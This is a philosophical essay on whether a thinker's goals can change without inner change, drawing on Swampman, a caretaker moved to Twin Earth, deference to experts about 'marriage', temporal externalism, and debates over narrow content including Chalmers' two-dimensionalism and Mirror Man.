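In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produces a physical duplicate of him, whom he called Swampman. Davidson's friends would notice nothing unusual. But on an etiological theory, functions depend on history, and Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of him has a function. If the content of a desire depends on functions, Swampman doesn't want anything, even when he says "I'd like a glass of water," a conclusion many people find incredible.

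Dretske replied with a similar story about a car. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, exact except that the "gas gauge" doesn't move. Nobody made the gauge to measure anything, so there is nothing it fails to do, though we are tempted at first to call it broken. Dretske thinks we should be equally ready to revise our first impression of Swampman.

Millikan replies that her theory is about what thoughts are, not what we would say about every imaginable case. Just as XYZ looks and tastes like water but isn't water, Swampman might look and sound like somebody with beliefs and desires but have none. Biologists already recognize kinds that depend on history. For example, a perfect copy of your daughter that formed by accident would not be your daughter.

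Millikan's reply shows how her theory could be right about Swampman, but the reason to accept the theory has to come from its success with real frogs and people. Consciousness raises another difficulty. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious depends only on his present physical state. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it will presumably seem to him that something is red. But if something seems red to him, he is already representing it. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, which many people will find even harder to accept than that he represents nothing.

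Swampman fits into Davidson's surroundings but lacks his past, whereas the caretaker has the right past for a goal about water but no longer lives where there is any. Millikan raises a case similar to the caretaker's in *On Swampkinds*. Normally Putnam's beliefs about his wife respond to what she does, and his intentions toward her affect her. If someone secretly moved him to Twin Earth in place of his twin, his thoughts would have the same history, but a different woman would prompt his beliefs and be affected by his intentions. Someone who thinks Swampman has no desires because he has no history can still doubt that history alone is enough for Putnam's thoughts to remain about his wife, or for the caretaker's goal to remain about water.

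### What the caretaker's goal is for

Fodor's theory doesn't allow the caretaker's goal to change slowly. A woman born on Twin Earth could be in exactly the same inner state as the caretaker this morning, standing at the same sink. The same present laws apply to both women, so if only present laws determine what they want, they must want the same thing. Perhaps the woman born there wants XYZ, in which case the caretaker wanted it as soon as she arrived. It seems more likely that "water" covers both liquids for both women, because as long as they couldn't tell the liquids apart, anything that stopped one from making them think "water" would also stop the other. In that case the caretaker's goal never changes, and either liquid would always have satisfied it.

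If present use fixes content, her goal also changes on arrival, because her concept, like the coin detector, immediately becomes useful for handling the local liquid. Both accounts therefore have trouble explaining how she could be mistaken when she applies "water" to the liquid in the sink on her first morning, since "water" would already cover XYZ.

Dretske and Millikan can easily explain the mistake. The caretaker's concept got its function on Earth, where it indicated water and helped her deal with it. Like the doorbell after the squirrels arrive, the concept no longer indicates what it is supposed to. In the strict version of the case, where she keeps nothing from one day to the next, no new learning can give the concept another function, so her goal will always be about water. A caretaker who forms memories might come to want XYZ if her successes with it count as training. But she is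 mostly practicing habits she already had, and the idea of recruitment doesn't settle whether reinforcing an old habit gives it a new function.

On a theory based on recent selection, if nothing selects among the strict caretaker's states after she arrives, the last relevant selection becomes less recent each year. Her concept might eventually lose its function, as the penguin's flippers lost the function of flying, and her goal would then be about nothing. Peter Schwartz's amendment to the theory might prevent this. He suggests that a trait with no variation for selection to work on keeps its function as long as it is still useful. The caretaker's concept is still useful, but for handling XYZ, and it is unclear whether that counts as the same usefulness it had before.

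The outcome changes if the goal would fade unless the sight of a full tank renewed it each day. Justin Garson argues that selection can consist in retaining some things and losing others, without any copying. In that sense, the caretaker's goal survives each day because it works, while goals that achieve nothing fade. After a few years, all the recent selection has involved XYZ, so her goal could come to be about XYZ even though she is the same inside every morning. But the frog's problem applies here too. A full tank renews the goal because it looks full, and H2O would have looked the same. If selection retained the goal for producing a tank of clear liquid, the goal has not switched from one liquid to the other.

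Dennett would not expect the question of which liquid the caretaker wants to have an answer at every stage. On her first day, nearly everything supports interpreting her goal as being about water. After many years, her past on Earth still supports that interpretation, but her daily success with XYZ supports interpreting the goal as being about XYZ. If the two interpretations are equally good, there is no fact about which liquid she wants, much as Field thought there was no fact about which quantity Newton meant by "mass." In the strict version, this could last for the rest of her life. If someone explained the chemistry to her and offered to ship in some H2O, she would have to decide whether to drain the tank. On Dennett's view, her decision would give the goal a definite content it had lacked.

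## The community: whose usage an unchanged thinker follows

Contact with XYZ cannot easily change a caretaker's goal if she keeps no trace of that contact from one day to the next. Other people might change her goal more easily, because someone can rely on experts she has never met to settle what a word applies to, and those experts can start using the word differently without telling her.

Suppose a trustee runs a small fund with the goal "protect marriages," which pays for counselling when a marriage is in trouble. Couples in her town can take vows before witnesses or sign a civil register. When she learned the word "marriage," the town's lawyers applied it only to couples who had taken vows. Over the years, the lawyers drift into applying it only to couples who have signed the register. The trustee has a vague idea of marriage as the official way for two people to bind themselves to each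 other. She has always left the details to the lawyers, and nobody tells her about the new usage.

Her deference could then change her goal as follows:

1. What "marriage" applies to in her thoughts depends on how the experts use the word.
2. The experts begin to use it for something else.
3. She is as ready as ever to accept what they say, and nothing else in her changes.
4. So her thought "protect marriages" now concerns different couples.

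She does not have to consult a lawyer for her goal to change, just as Burge's arthritis patient did not have to see his doctor. If she did consult one, she would learn something, so the change in her goal would come with an inner change.

Vows and the register work as they did before, so only the content of the trustee's goal has changed. A law dissolving every unregistered union would have been more like the election of a new president. The argument doesn't require "marriage" to be an indexical meaning "whatever the lawyers here call marriage," since the trustee is thinking about couples, not lawyers.

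The weak point is the first step, because it leaves open which experts count. They could be the people who taught her the word, the people who practice law now, or people in some future who have thought the matter through.

### Three couples

Suppose that after enough experience and reflection, the townspeople would agree that a marriage is a lasting commitment between two people, whatever formalities they have gone through. The town has three couples:

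- Ana and Luis are devoted to each other. They took vows but never signed the register.
- Ruth and Karl signed the register to get cheaper insurance. They took no vows and don't expect to stay together.
- Mei and Tom have been devoted to each other for twenty years and have done neither.

Suppose the trustee's goal is satisfied if every marriage in town survives. The table shows which couples the goal concerns in each of three possible outcomes, and whether it is satisfied.

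| Whose usage counts | Marriages in town | Only Ana and Luis stay together | Only Ruth and Karl stay together | Only Ruth and Karl part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyers who taught her | Ana and Luis | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| The lawyers of today | Ruth and Karl | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| An idealised future community | Ana and Luis, Mei and Tom | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

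If she defers to the people who taught her the word, her goal never changes, because she learned it only once. Her goal also stays the same if she defers to an idealised future community, as long as what that community would eventually agree on doesn't change. In that case, the lawyers have only replaced one mistaken view of marriage with another. Her goal changes only if she defers to today's lawyers.

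Idealised deference has the odd result that nobody in town may know which couples her goal is about. We accept something like this for the word "water" in 1750, when nobody knew the chemistry. It is harder to accept for marriage, which has no hidden structure, like water's chemistry, for the town to discover.

### Who decides whom she follows?

The trustee's history suggests that she follows her teachers' usage. If she intended to use the word as they did, like the speakers in Kripke's chains, that intention still holds when other people's usage changes. But a whole community can't be bound to earlier usage forever. Lassiter (2008), in *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, discusses the word "bead," which comes from an Old English word for a prayer. People counted their prayers on a rosary, and some listeners took talk of counting "beads" to be about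 the little balls on the string. Those listeners were wrong at the time, but anyone who now used "bead" to mean a prayer would be wrong.

Perhaps the trustee's word means whatever the community she lives in uses it to mean. Lassiter objects that the world is not naturally divided into speech communities. From Assam to Afghanistan, neighboring villages understand each other despite slight differences in speech, but the region as a whole has hundreds of mutually unintelligible forms. There is no natural boundary that determines whose usage a villager in the middle has to follow.

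His solution is that the speaker's own dispositions determine the community. What a word means when she uses it depends on whom she would defer to about it if she had the appropriate information. We would defer to Gödel's parents about his name, but not to the Arab traders whose use of "Madagascar" Marco Polo misunderstood, because we have no interest in communicating with those traders.

In the trustee's case, something inside her selects the community, and the community supplies the usage. If someone told her the whole story, she might say "Then I've been trying to protect couples who took vows," or "Then I should be helping Ruth and Karl." She could have had either disposition from the start. So a thinker's goal can change without any inner change, but only if she is disposed to follow current usage.

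The salad green that the British call "chicory" is called "endive" in America, and vice versa. As Jackman points out in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, an American might accept an Englishman's correction about "chicory" only because she doesn't know that the two countries use the word differently. If she knew, she would presumably thank him and go on meaning what she meant before. Her readiness to accept correction is therefore not enough to make her word follow British usage. Jackman thinks it might do so if she talked about chicory a great deal in England and no longer did in North America. If she kept moving back and forth, he expects that the word's meaning would become indeterminate.

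The trustee's case is a little different because she hasn't moved and has no other lawyers to consult. She might still object that the lawyers have changed the word's meaning. I think she would be much more willing to follow them if they said they had been wrong about what marriage is than if they said they had found a more convenient use for the term.

Lassiter also has a view of correction on which the trustee's goal would not change at all. He holds that a speaker who accepts correction changes which word she matches with a concept, and that she can have the concept independently of the word. He is writing about the meanings of words, and he doubts that arguments of this kind reveal much about minds. On his view, a drift in the lawyers' usage could change what the trustee's *sentence* "I want to protect marriages" means while she goes on wanting the same thing, so that she now misreports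 what she wants.

This is plausible for someone with a clear idea of what she wants to protect. If the trustee had always cared specifically about vows, the lawyers could hardly make her care about a register by changing how they talk. But her vague idea fits both arrangements equally well, so it can't determine on its own which couples she wants to protect.

### Do we switch all the time?

If what people want follows local usage, their goals might change often. Philosophers have argued about how often such switches happen, but they were asking whether externalists can explain how we know our own thoughts. Ted Warfield argued in 1992 that we can know them without ruling out bizarre possibilities such as a secret trip to Twin Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to seeing a barn from the road, when you don't normally have to check that it isn't a painted front.

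Peter Ludlow replied in *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and the Prevalence of Slow Switching* (1995) that real switches are common. An American who emigrates to Britain without knowing about the two salad greens could end up thinking about a different plant. Ludlow also gives the example of "pragmatism," which refers to different but similar-looking doctrines in different philosophical circles. A philosopher who moves between circles might come to have beliefs about a different doctrine without noticing. A great many words vary in meaning between groups in this way, and most people belong to several groups.

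Warfield answered in 1997 that even frequent switching wouldn't make externalism incompatible with self-knowledge. At most, we would lack such knowledge in the actual world, while people in a world without switches could still have it. Ludlow thought it would be bad enough if externalists had to deny that we actually have it. Both points seem right to me, since self-knowledge could be possible under externalism even if we don't have it. Ludlow's point is more relevant to whether people's goals change without their noticing.

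But his examples don't show that such changes are frequent. Most externalists think that a brief visit to a new group doesn't change the content of a person's thoughts, and Jackman's point about deference means that even a longer stay may not. Jackman also answers a related argument by Keith Butler, who imagines a brand of cola with slightly different recipes in Europe and the United States. Butler thinks an externalist must say that a person who drinks it in both places acquires two concepts without knowing it. Jackman replies that a cola's brand depends on which company produces it, so the two versions are the same cola despite their different recipes, while a rival's copy would be a different cola even if its recipe were identical.

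The same reply works for some differences in marriage rules. If one country requires a ceremony and another requires only a signature, an emigrant may have a single concept of marriage that covers both. A difference in the local rules does not by itself show that the word has a different meaning.

In later work, Ludlow holds that we routinely negotiate "micro-languages" as we move between groups. If he is right, differences in meaning are even more common than his early examples suggest. But people who negotiate the meaning of a word are learning and adjusting as they talk, so frequent changes of this kind would not show that goals often change in people who stay the same inside.

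### The first aeroplane

People might never reach the idealised future in the table. But some philosophers think that what people actually go on to say can help determine what someone means now, a view close to Michaelson's Futurism about names. The standard example comes from Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), and Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) adapts it.

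Edwin lives on an isolated island where all birds fly and nothing else does. His people use the word "ave" and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Nothing they have said or done settles whether "ave" means "bird" or "flying thing." One day Edwin sees aeroplanes overhead and calls them aves without hesitation. When one lands, he realizes that not all aves are alive. He thinks he had always meant "flying thing" and had a false belief about aves.

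But if he had first come across a plane on the ground, he would have said without hesitation that it wasn't an ave. When he saw it take off, he would have concluded that some things besides aves can fly, and he would have thought he had meant *bird* all along. He wouldn't think he had changed the meaning of the word in either case.

*Temporal externalism* is the view that later usage can help fix what someone meant earlier. On this view, what Edwin meant before he saw any planes depends on how he first happened to see one. If a neighbor relied on Edwin's judgment about aves and died before the planes came, the way Edwin first saw a plane could also determine what the neighbor had meant.

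Jackman adds a real example. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later they named a different-looking kind from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra." They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and belong to one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet," said in 1820, is true given what happened later, but would have been false if the name had come to cover the whole species.

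To make this precise, Jackman evaluates a statement relative to a *history*, a complete course of events that includes the future. A statement is *settled true* at a given moment if it is true in every history that is still possible then. "Grant's zebra has stripes" was settled true in 1820 because it comes out true whichever way the name develops. "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was not yet settled, but it is now settled that it was true in 1820. (If determinism is true, only one history was ever possible, and everything was settled from the start.)

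Wilson did not draw this conclusion. He thought the evidence for what a word applies to should come from people's practice at the time, and suggested treating "ave" roughly as Field treated "mass." Before the planes came, "ave" would partially denote both birds and flying things, and "All aves lay eggs" would be neither true nor false. Jackman concedes there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his view to Wilson's. But he thinks people who already let past usage and other speakers help determine content have no good reason to leave out future usage.

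Jackman argues that future usage can help determine what we mean now even though it can't affect us. Someone who buys a lottery ticket on Monday has bought the winning ticket if his number comes up on Saturday, and this doesn't require Saturday's draw to change anything on Monday. The trustee's case strengthens Jackman's argument, because the lawyers' new usage hasn't affected her either. Nobody has told her about it. Anyone who thinks their usage can still change her goal needs a different reason to exclude future usage.

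The lottery comparison is less helpful for explaining what people do. We expect a person's goals to explain her actions, but the fact that a ticket will win doesn't explain why anyone bought it. Jackman replies that deference to other people already raises this problem, so dependence on the future doesn't add a new one.

### Brown's objections

In *Against Temporal Externalism* (2000), Jessica Brown objects, among other things, that the view has implausible consequences for how biologists and other scientists who classify things gain their knowledge. In the zebra case, a naturalist in 1820 could have examined the feet of every zebra in Kenya, and whether he was right that Grant's zebra has striped feet would still have depended on where other people went exploring. Stoneham rejects this objection in *Temporal Externalism* (2003), as well as one about the view's implications for people's dispositions.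 A defender could say that the naturalist knew all about the feet of Kenyan zebras and was ignorant only of how widely the name would turn out to apply.

Critics also object that temporal externalism conflicts with our ordinary linguistic practice. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman replies that they confuse how we report other people's thoughts with our general beliefs about meaning. We readily report that someone in 1820 was talking about Grant's zebra, even if we would deny, when asked, that later events could have affected what that person was talking about.

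This answer is only partial, because it also matters how speakers would react. If people took back such reports on learning that they depended on an explorer's route, their general belief about meaning would be part of the practice too. Haukioja's *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) explains what it would take for temporal externalism to be true in terms of "burden-shifting" dispositions (roughly, dispositions to let something outside the speaker determine what her word applies to). He argues that existing thought experiments give us reason to expect the view to be true of some words for natural kinds, which is a much more modest claim than one about words in general.

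Tanesini (2014) is more ambitious, arguing in *Temporal externalism* that we can make thoughts fully intelligible only from the point of view of the future. Interest in the view has also grown among philosophers who work on *conceptual engineering*, the attempt to improve the concepts we use. Jackman's *Construction and continuity* is subtitled "conceptual engineering without conceptual change," and temporal externalism suggests how that could work. Someone who persuades people to use a word in a new way may be helping to settle what they meant all along. Derek Ball defends the view in his book *Definition and Dispute* (2024), arguing that it best explains the facts. The strength of this argument depends on whether older forms of externalism can explain the same facts without appealing to the future.

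### Has the meaning changed, or have people learned something?

Only some later uses of a word are evidence of what people meant by it before. English speakers once used "girl" for children of either sex, and they weren't making a mistake about boys. Jackman therefore counts later usage only if it develops in a direction that was already open. It has to keep enough of the firmly held beliefs and applications that people had at the time, and no rival way of making their usage consistent may keep significantly more. In his reply to critics, he also limits temporal externalism to changes made for epistemic reasons, such as learning that two animals interbred, and excludes changes made for pragmatic reasons, such as wanting a handier word.

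In the trustee's town, the lawyers firmly applied "marriage" to couples with vows and withheld it from those who had only signed the register. Their new usage reverses this, so the case looks like that of "girl." Temporal externalism then gives no reason to think that the trustee's goal was about registered couples all along. Whether it is about them now still depends on whose usage she follows.

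Suppose instead that the lawyers had been as vague as she was, and that usage later settled on registered couples because people thought they had come to understand marriage better. Her goal would then have concerned registered couples from the beginning, so it would not have changed. An internally identical trustee in a town where usage settled on couples who had taken vows would still have had a different goal.

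Many countries have opened marriage to same-sex couples, and people disagree about how to describe this. Some think the meaning of "marriage" changed, while others think earlier generations were wrong about who could marry. One could also say that only the law changed. Someone may have wanted to protect marriages since 1960 without learning that same-sex couples can now marry. If earlier generations were wrong, her goal has always covered same-sex marriages. If the meaning changed, her goal covers them only if she follows present usage. If only the law changed, her goal has the same content as before and now applies to more couples.

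Later usage might also fail to settle what a word meant earlier. Suppose the trustee's town uses "marriage" vaguely at first and then splits in two. One half comes to use the word for couples with vows, and the other for any couple with a lasting commitment. Jackman holds that neither half is then entitled to read its own usage back into the past, and that the word's earlier meaning is indeterminate. He allows a treatment like Field's for such cases. On that treatment, if Ana and Luis part, the trustee's goal has failed, because they are married on both readings. If they stay together and Mei and Tom part, there is no fact about whether the trustee has succeeded.

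## What stays the same inside: narrow content and the explanation of action

Even if the caretaker's goal has changed, her behavior won't reveal it. After twenty years on Twin Earth, she turns on the tap at the same moments as her duplicate on Earth, whether or not they now want different liquids. The trustee approves the same payments as she would have if the lawyers had never changed their usage. Internalists infer that one kind of content has stayed the same and that psychology needs it. They call it *narrow content*, which two thinkers must share if they are alike inside. *Wide content* can differ between such thinkers, as it does between Oscar's hope for water and his twin's hope for twater.

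### The argument from explanation

Jerry Fodor gave an influential argument for narrow content in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* outlines it roughly like this:

1. Beliefs and desires cause behavior because of their content.
2. A thing's power to cause effects depends only on what it is like inside.
3. Wide content can differ between thinkers who are alike inside.
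4. So beliefs and desires must also have narrow content, and that is the content that explains behavior.

The second step is the controversial one, but there are two reasons to accept it. First, the caretaker's surroundings can affect what she does only by affecting her body. Second, we compare powers under the same conditions. An astronaut who lifts a 100-kilogram weight on the Moon is not necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth. Likewise, the caretaker has no special power to obtain XYZ, since her duplicate would also obtain it from the same tap.

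Burge replied in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986) and a later paper. He agrees that causes act locally but denies that we must classify them by their local features. Suppose an animal has an organ that pumps waste but is so like a heart that a surgeon could swap the two. Burge argues that it would still be reasonable to distinguish them, because we usually identify a thing's causal powers by what it does in its normal environment. He also argues that psychologists already classify mental states by their surroundings, citing David Marr's theory of vision. Gabriel Segal and Frances Egan dispute this reading of Marr.

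Burge shows that a science may sort things by their surroundings, but it is less clear that the surroundings help to explain their effects. A burn from a lamp hurts as much as a sunburn, so someone explaining the pain can leave out the sun. Burge's appeal to a normal environment is also hard to apply to the caretaker. On her first morning her normal environment is presumably still Earth, but after twenty years it might be either planet.

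In 1991 Fodor weakened his second step. He granted that some facts about a thing's surroundings affect what it can cause. Being a planet does, for example, but being in a universe where a certain coin landed heads does not. His test was roughly that such a fact is causally irrelevant to any result it is logically connected to. For example, wanting water leads people to search for water, but this is not a discovery about causes, because nothing counts as a search for water unless thoughts about water prompt it. Fodor concluded that wide content fails the test. By 1995, however, he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology. Others still defend the original argument, as Cressida Gaukroger did in 2017.

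### What could twins share?

Segal argues in *A Slim Book about Narrow Content* (2000) that twins share ordinary content. People have had concepts of ghosts, witches and phlogiston, and these concepts guided their reasoning even though none of these things exist. People who believe in ghosts would behave the same way whether or not ghosts existed. This suggests that even when a kind is real, the concept that guides action does not depend on it. If Segal is right, the caretaker's goal never changes. XYZ would presumably always have satisfied it, since XYZ satisfies the matching goal of a woman who grew up on Twin Earth.

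The argument is suggestive at best, because two states might guide action in the same way even if only one of them represents something real. For example, a map of an invented island might lead a sailor along the same course as a map of a real one.

Brian Loar accepted that ordinary belief reports often convey wide content. In *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988), he distinguished this "social" content from "psychological" content, which captures how things are from the thinker's point of view. He held that the clause after "believes that" is only loosely related to psychological content, as Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) note in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*. On this view, we can truly report that the caretaker wants XYZ in the tank and her duplicate wants water without implying any psychological difference between them.

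Kripke's story of Pierre shows why someone might want a second kind of content even without Twin Earth. As a boy in France, Pierre has a belief that he expresses by saying "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to London, learns English from his neighbors, and decides that London is not pretty, never realizing that it is the city he calls Londres. His two beliefs contradict each other in wide content, yet he has made no error of reasoning and could not discover the contradiction just by thinking. It is natural to suppose that the beliefs differ in narrow content.

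In 1987, Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. The function for Oscar's thought yields a thought about H2O given a life on Earth and one about XYZ given a life on Twin Earth. The context has to include where a person acquired her concepts, or the content of her thoughts would change the moment she traveled from one planet to the other. In the notation used earlier, this narrow content is $C(I, E)$ with $I$ held fixed and $E$ allowed to vary.

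So, by definition, an unchanged caretaker keeps her goal's narrow content. But we still don't know what the function yields for a life on Earth followed by twenty years on Twin Earth, and the theories of contact, function and deference disagree about this.

Another problem, which Fodor noticed, is that narrow content cannot by itself be true or false. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and both Oscar and his twin think "Lake Superior is full of water." The twin is right and Oscar is wrong, though their thoughts have the same narrow content. Similarly, nothing counts as satisfying the caretaker's goal, in Fodor's narrow sense, until we specify a context.

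### Two dimensions

Chalmers (2002), in *The Components of Content*, tries to give narrow content truth conditions of its own. The procedure for the thought "there is water in the tank" has five steps:

1. Consider all the ways the world might be that the caretaker could not rule out by reasoning alone, without evidence. The lakes might contain H2O, for instance, or they might contain XYZ. Chalmers calls a fully detailed possibility of this kind a *scenario*.
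2. Mark a person and a time in each scenario as its *center*. If a universe contains both planets, the caretaker also has to know which one she is on, and when.
3. Describe the scenario without words such as "water" that have Twin Earth counterparts.
4. Ask whether, *if the scenario is actual*, there is water in the tank. The answers for all scenarios make up the thought's *epistemic intension*.
5. Now take the actual world as given, and ask of each other possibility whether there *would have been* water in the tank. These answers make up the *subjunctive intension*.

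The fourth and fifth steps can give different results. If it turns out that our lakes have always contained XYZ, then water is XYZ. But given that our lakes in fact contain H2O, they would not have contained water if they had been filled with XYZ.

Chalmers works through a similar example about a swimming pool. The table compares the caretaker before her move with a twin who has always lived on Twin Earth. Each thinks "there is water in the tank," and the liquid in the lakes has never changed in either scenario.

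| Scenario | Treated as actual by either woman | Treated as a mere possibility by the caretaker | Treated as a mere possibility by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O in the lakes, H2O in the tank | True | True | False |
| XYZ in the lakes, XYZ in the tank | True | False | True |
| XYZ in the lakes, H2O in the tank | False | True | False |
| H2O in the lakes, XYZ in the tank | False | False | True |

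The women have the same answers in the first column, so the epistemic intension is narrow. Their answers differ in every row of the other two columns, so the subjunctive intension is wide.

Chalmers treats Burge's arthritis patient in the same way. The patient should give up his belief about his thigh if he accepts that the doctors around him use "arthritis" only for a disease of the joints, and keep it if he accepts that they use the word more broadly. The same judgments are rational in both of his lives. By the same reasoning, the trustee's idea of marriage has a constant epistemic intension, which picks out roughly whatever the people she defers to call "marriage." If the town stopped using the word, the intension might pick out nothing.

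### The center moves

None of these scenarios contains a traveler. To include one, let $D(V, W)$ be the truth value of "there is water in the tank" in a possible world $W$, on the assumption that scenario $V$ is actual. Chalmers holds that $D$ depends only on what is inside the thinker. Let $V_t$ be the actual scenario, centered on the caretaker at time $t$. Her thought's wide content at that time is then the function

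$$W \mapsto D(V_t, W).$$

As the years pass, the center of her scenario moves forward in time, so her wide content can change while $D$ stays the same, much as "today" refers to a new day each morning.

Whether it does change depends on what she ought to conclude about "water" if she learned her whole history. Suppose she spent ten years on Earth before the move and has handled equal amounts of liquid every year of her life. Here are three ways she might judge, and the liquid that "water" would pick out at different times:

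| What she goes by | Night before the move | First morning on Twin Earth | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liquid she learned the word from | H2O | H2O | H2O |
| The liquid she has dealt with most | H2O | H2O | XYZ |
| The liquid around her now | H2O | XYZ | XYZ |

Each row describes a woman whose narrow content never changes, but her wide content changes in the second and third rows. Chalmers describes what "water" picks out as the dominant clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around the person at the center. Taken literally, this description would put everyone in the third row, but he warns that it is only an approximation. In his Twin Earth scenarios the liquid "is and always has been" XYZ, so we can't use them to decide which row is right.

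The second row also applies to a caretaker who remembers nothing from one day to the next, because a scenario includes everything that has happened to her, whether or not she remembers it. If she would go by the liquid she has dealt with most, the dealings she has forgotten count too. Evans and Devitt, by contrast, gave little reason to think that contact with XYZ could change her goal if it left no trace in her.

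### Which content explains what she does?

To argue that epistemic content explains action, Chalmers varies epistemic and subjunctive content separately. Suppose Lois Lane tries to cut Clark Kent's hair and the scissors break. She will react differently than if she had thought she was cutting Superman's hair, even though the subjunctive content is the same because Clark Kent is Superman. Now suppose the film star Cary Grant was a hoax by animators. A fan's thoughts about him would have had no ordinary subjunctive content, but she would have gone to the same films. In general, behavior changes with epistemic content and stays the same when only subjunctive content changes.

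One might object that this test is too easy to pass. Thinkers who are alike inside move alike, so any feature that depends only on their insides would pass, including their brain chemistry. The comparison of twins shows that the causes of movement are internal, but not that they are a kind of content. Chalmers has a better case with people who are not twins. Two people with very different brains can both think "I am hungry" and go looking for food, and their shared epistemic content explains why they act alike.

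In one of his examples, Bev goes to the pub because she wants to see Smith and believes that Smith is there. Suppose instead that she wants to see Batman, still believes that Smith is at the pub, and doesn't know that Smith is Batman. Her desire and her belief still concern the same man, but together they give her no reason to go. To produce an action together, a belief and a desire must concern the same thing and present it in the same way.

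This weakens one argument for externalism about desire. Oscar's twin goes to the tap whenever he is thirsty, which seemed to show that his desire and his belief about the tap must concern the same liquid. An internalist can reply that the two only need to match in narrow content. The same reply helps those who think the caretaker ends up with a new belief about twater and an old goal about water. Her reasoning at the sink is no more irrational than Pierre's beliefs about London, even though it seemed fallacious on that view.

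The caretaker's surroundings help to explain whether she succeeds, and her history helps to explain how she came to be in her present state. Chalmers denies only that her surroundings and history explain her actions by giving her thoughts their wide content.

### Stalnaker's objections

Robert Stalnaker doubts that we can separate a belief from its content and then ask what content it would have had on Twin Earth. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, illustrates Stalnaker's reasons with a dog called Fido. Saying that Fido thinks a treat is coming amounts to expecting him to wag his tail and stare at the closet where the treats are. We can do this without assuming that his head contains a separate item that we could move to another planet and reinterpret.

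Stalnaker and Ned Block raised a related problem for theories like Fodor's. To work out the function, we have to imagine Oscar's thought in other contexts, so we have to know what makes it the same thought. If it only has to be the same string of mental symbols, in some contexts it will mean that dogs have fur. If it has to keep its wide content, Oscar's twin can't have it. If it has to keep its narrow content, the account is circular.

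Chalmers replies that his account doesn't require anyone in a scenario to have the thought. The caretaker considers the scenario from where she is and asks what would follow if it were actual. For example, her thought "someone is thinking" is false in a scenario without thinkers, even though nobody there could think it.

This answers the question of what to hold constant, but it makes the account depend on the third step of the procedure. Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer have questioned whether any vocabulary could describe scenarios fully without words that have Twin Earth counterparts. Even "liquid" may have such a counterpart, since on some Twin Earth the lakes might hold sand so fine that it flows. It is also unclear how to apply the account to Fido, who presumably wants his treat but can't consider hypotheses about the whole universe.

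Stalnaker accepts that Pierre's case calls for a distinction between how the world is according to Pierre and what the sentences reporting his beliefs ordinarily express. But he sees no reason to assume that the world according to Pierre depends only on what is inside him. If he is right, the caretaker's point of view on her tank could also depend on where she has lived.

### Mirror Man

The longest critique of narrow content is Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's 2018 book *Narrow Content*. They point out that we could easily assign a narrow content to every thought, for example by assigning the same content to all of them. Internalists therefore have to explain what else narrow content is supposed to do. One reasonable demand is that a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which it occurs, should determine whether the thought is true.

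Several cases show that the circumstances have to include the thinker and the time. Two duplicates sit in identical offices, each thinking "I am in room 250," and only one is right. If their thoughts have the same content, whether a thought is true must also depend on who is thinking it. In *Précis of Narrow Content* (2020), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne add Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats endlessly. Some of her thoughts are exactly alike inside but true at one time and false at another, so the time matters too. The caretaker who wakes in the same state every morning is a similar case.

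Chalmers's centers include a person and a time, so he can handle both cases. Mirror Man is a harder case. His brain is perfectly symmetrical, and he thinks "Kit is human" once in each half. One thought is about a person on one side of him, and the other is about a wax replica on the other side. The thoughts are internally alike, so they must have the same narrow content. They also have the same thinker and occur at the same time in the same world, but only one is true.

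An internalist could add the thought itself to the circumstances. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply that this makes the demand too easy to meet, since we could then give every thought the same content and attribute every difference in truth to the circumstances. They also argue that narrow content can't explain which thoughts follow from which by reasoning alone. Mirror Man's left-hand thought follows from itself but not from the right-hand one, although the two thoughts would have the same narrow content. This directly challenges Chalmers, who holds that epistemic content reflects such connections.

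Some replies target the Mirror Man example itself. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that the two halves of the brain are two thinkers, and Jerzak asks what makes Mirror Man one person rather than a pair of conjoined twins. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and concludes that none refutes internalism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples to which the reply about two thinkers doesn't apply.

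In *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content* (2020), Alex Byrne objects that internalism should concern whole people rather than individual thoughts, though he thinks this change strengthens the case against internalists. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne maintain in *Reply to Byrne* (2021) that a framework based on thoughts suits internalists better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they also concede that some of their criticisms of the person-based alternative are not decisive, and describe one version of it that Mirror Man would not threaten.

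The most promising reply allows narrow content to depend on particular experiences as well as on what they are like. Mirror Man's two thoughts could then be about "the person who caused *this* experience," with "this" picking out a different experience in each thought. Chalmers suggested this reply in a review of the book, and Bourget and Mendelovici defend it. They argue that the dispute was always about whether content depends on anything outside the thinker, and Mirror Man's two experiences are both inside him.

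This saves internalism but weakens the idea that an unchanged mind keeps its goals. Exact duplicates could differ in some of their contents, because they have different experiences, however similar. So could one person on different days. If the caretaker's thought is about the liquid that caused *this* experience, its narrow content could be different tomorrow even if she wakes in exactly the same condition.

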